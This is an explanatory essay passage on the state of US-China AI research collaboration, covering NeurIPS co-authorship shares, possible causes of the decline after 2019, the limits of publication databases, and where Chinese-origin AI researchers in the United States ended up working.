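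American and Chinese researchers still collaborate on a small scale at the top of the field. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025, roughly 3%, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. Whether that is a lot, as the headline suggests, depends on what one expected. Mengye Ren of New York University, the conference's communications chair that year, told The Wire China that there had been "very few, if any" such collaborations.

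### What the counts leave out

Zhang and colleagues conclude that political interventions increasingly shape who works with whom. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links a fall in machine learning's share of international papers from 2020 to 2024 to less joint work between China and the United States, which it attributes to the rivalry between the two countries. Both conclusions are plausible, but co-authorship records don't show why people did or didn't work together.

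The 2019 peak in the joint share fits several explanations, which overlap too much in time to separate. The China Initiative and new trouble over student visas both began in 2018, and the pandemic closed borders in early 2020. Over the same years, Chinese laboratories became good enough that their researchers had less need of an American partner, which would lower the joint share even if the two governments were on excellent terms.

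Comparisons could help separate these causes. If politics specific to AI were the main cause, collaboration between American and Chinese researchers should have fallen faster in AI than in fields that raise no political concern, and faster than collaboration between American and Canadian researchers in AI. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian defence and strategy think tank ASPI, draws on more than seven million papers in 74 technologies and also finds that joint work peaked in 2019. The decline was therefore probably not specific to AI. However, ASPI chose technologies of strategic importance, so its data can't rule out that political tension reduced collaboration in all of them.

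Interviews give better evidence of motives than databases do. Ren said that people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Databases don't record the talks that such worries prevented or the projects that people informally abandoned. The weakness of interviews is that people who agree to talk to a journalist about a chilling effect are likely to be those who have felt one.

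Databases also sort papers by where their authors work, regardless of where they come from. A paper by two Tsinghua graduates, one at Google and the other at Stanford, counts as purely American. If one of them moves back to Beijing and they keep writing together, their next paper counts as an international collaboration. Measuring that part of the exchange requires tracking individual researchers.

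### Where Chinese researchers work

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China, a rough sign of origin, and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

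Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts. The result partly answers the doubt about whether the high stay rate Zwetsloot found still holds. Among leading researchers, the rate seems to have changed little despite the China Initiative, the pandemic and the chip controls. With a sample of 100, the 95% margin of error is between six and seven points either way, so the true figure for this group could be as low as 80%.

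The ten who returned are a small but important group. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. Yang Zhilin returned to China after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot releases its Kimi models openly and many American start-ups now use them, so both countries have benefited, as they did from Microsoft Research Asia.

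Sheehan and Zhuang chose people who were already established in the United States in 2019, and such people have jobs, mortgages and children in school. Their rate of staying reveals little about a 22-year-old in Beijing deciding where to apply. For that they turn to changes in the conference's authors:

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Of Chinese origin | 29% | nearly half |
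| At American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

In 2019, 56% of authors with first degrees from China were at American institutions and 37% were at Chinese ones. In its later survey, the Paulson Institute noted that more were choosing to stay in China but did not publish a matching percentage. Sheehan and Zhuang admit that their evidence on new arrivals is limited. The professor who spoke to The Wire China about overreacting has noticed the same trend in admissions, where it is now "very hard" to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University.
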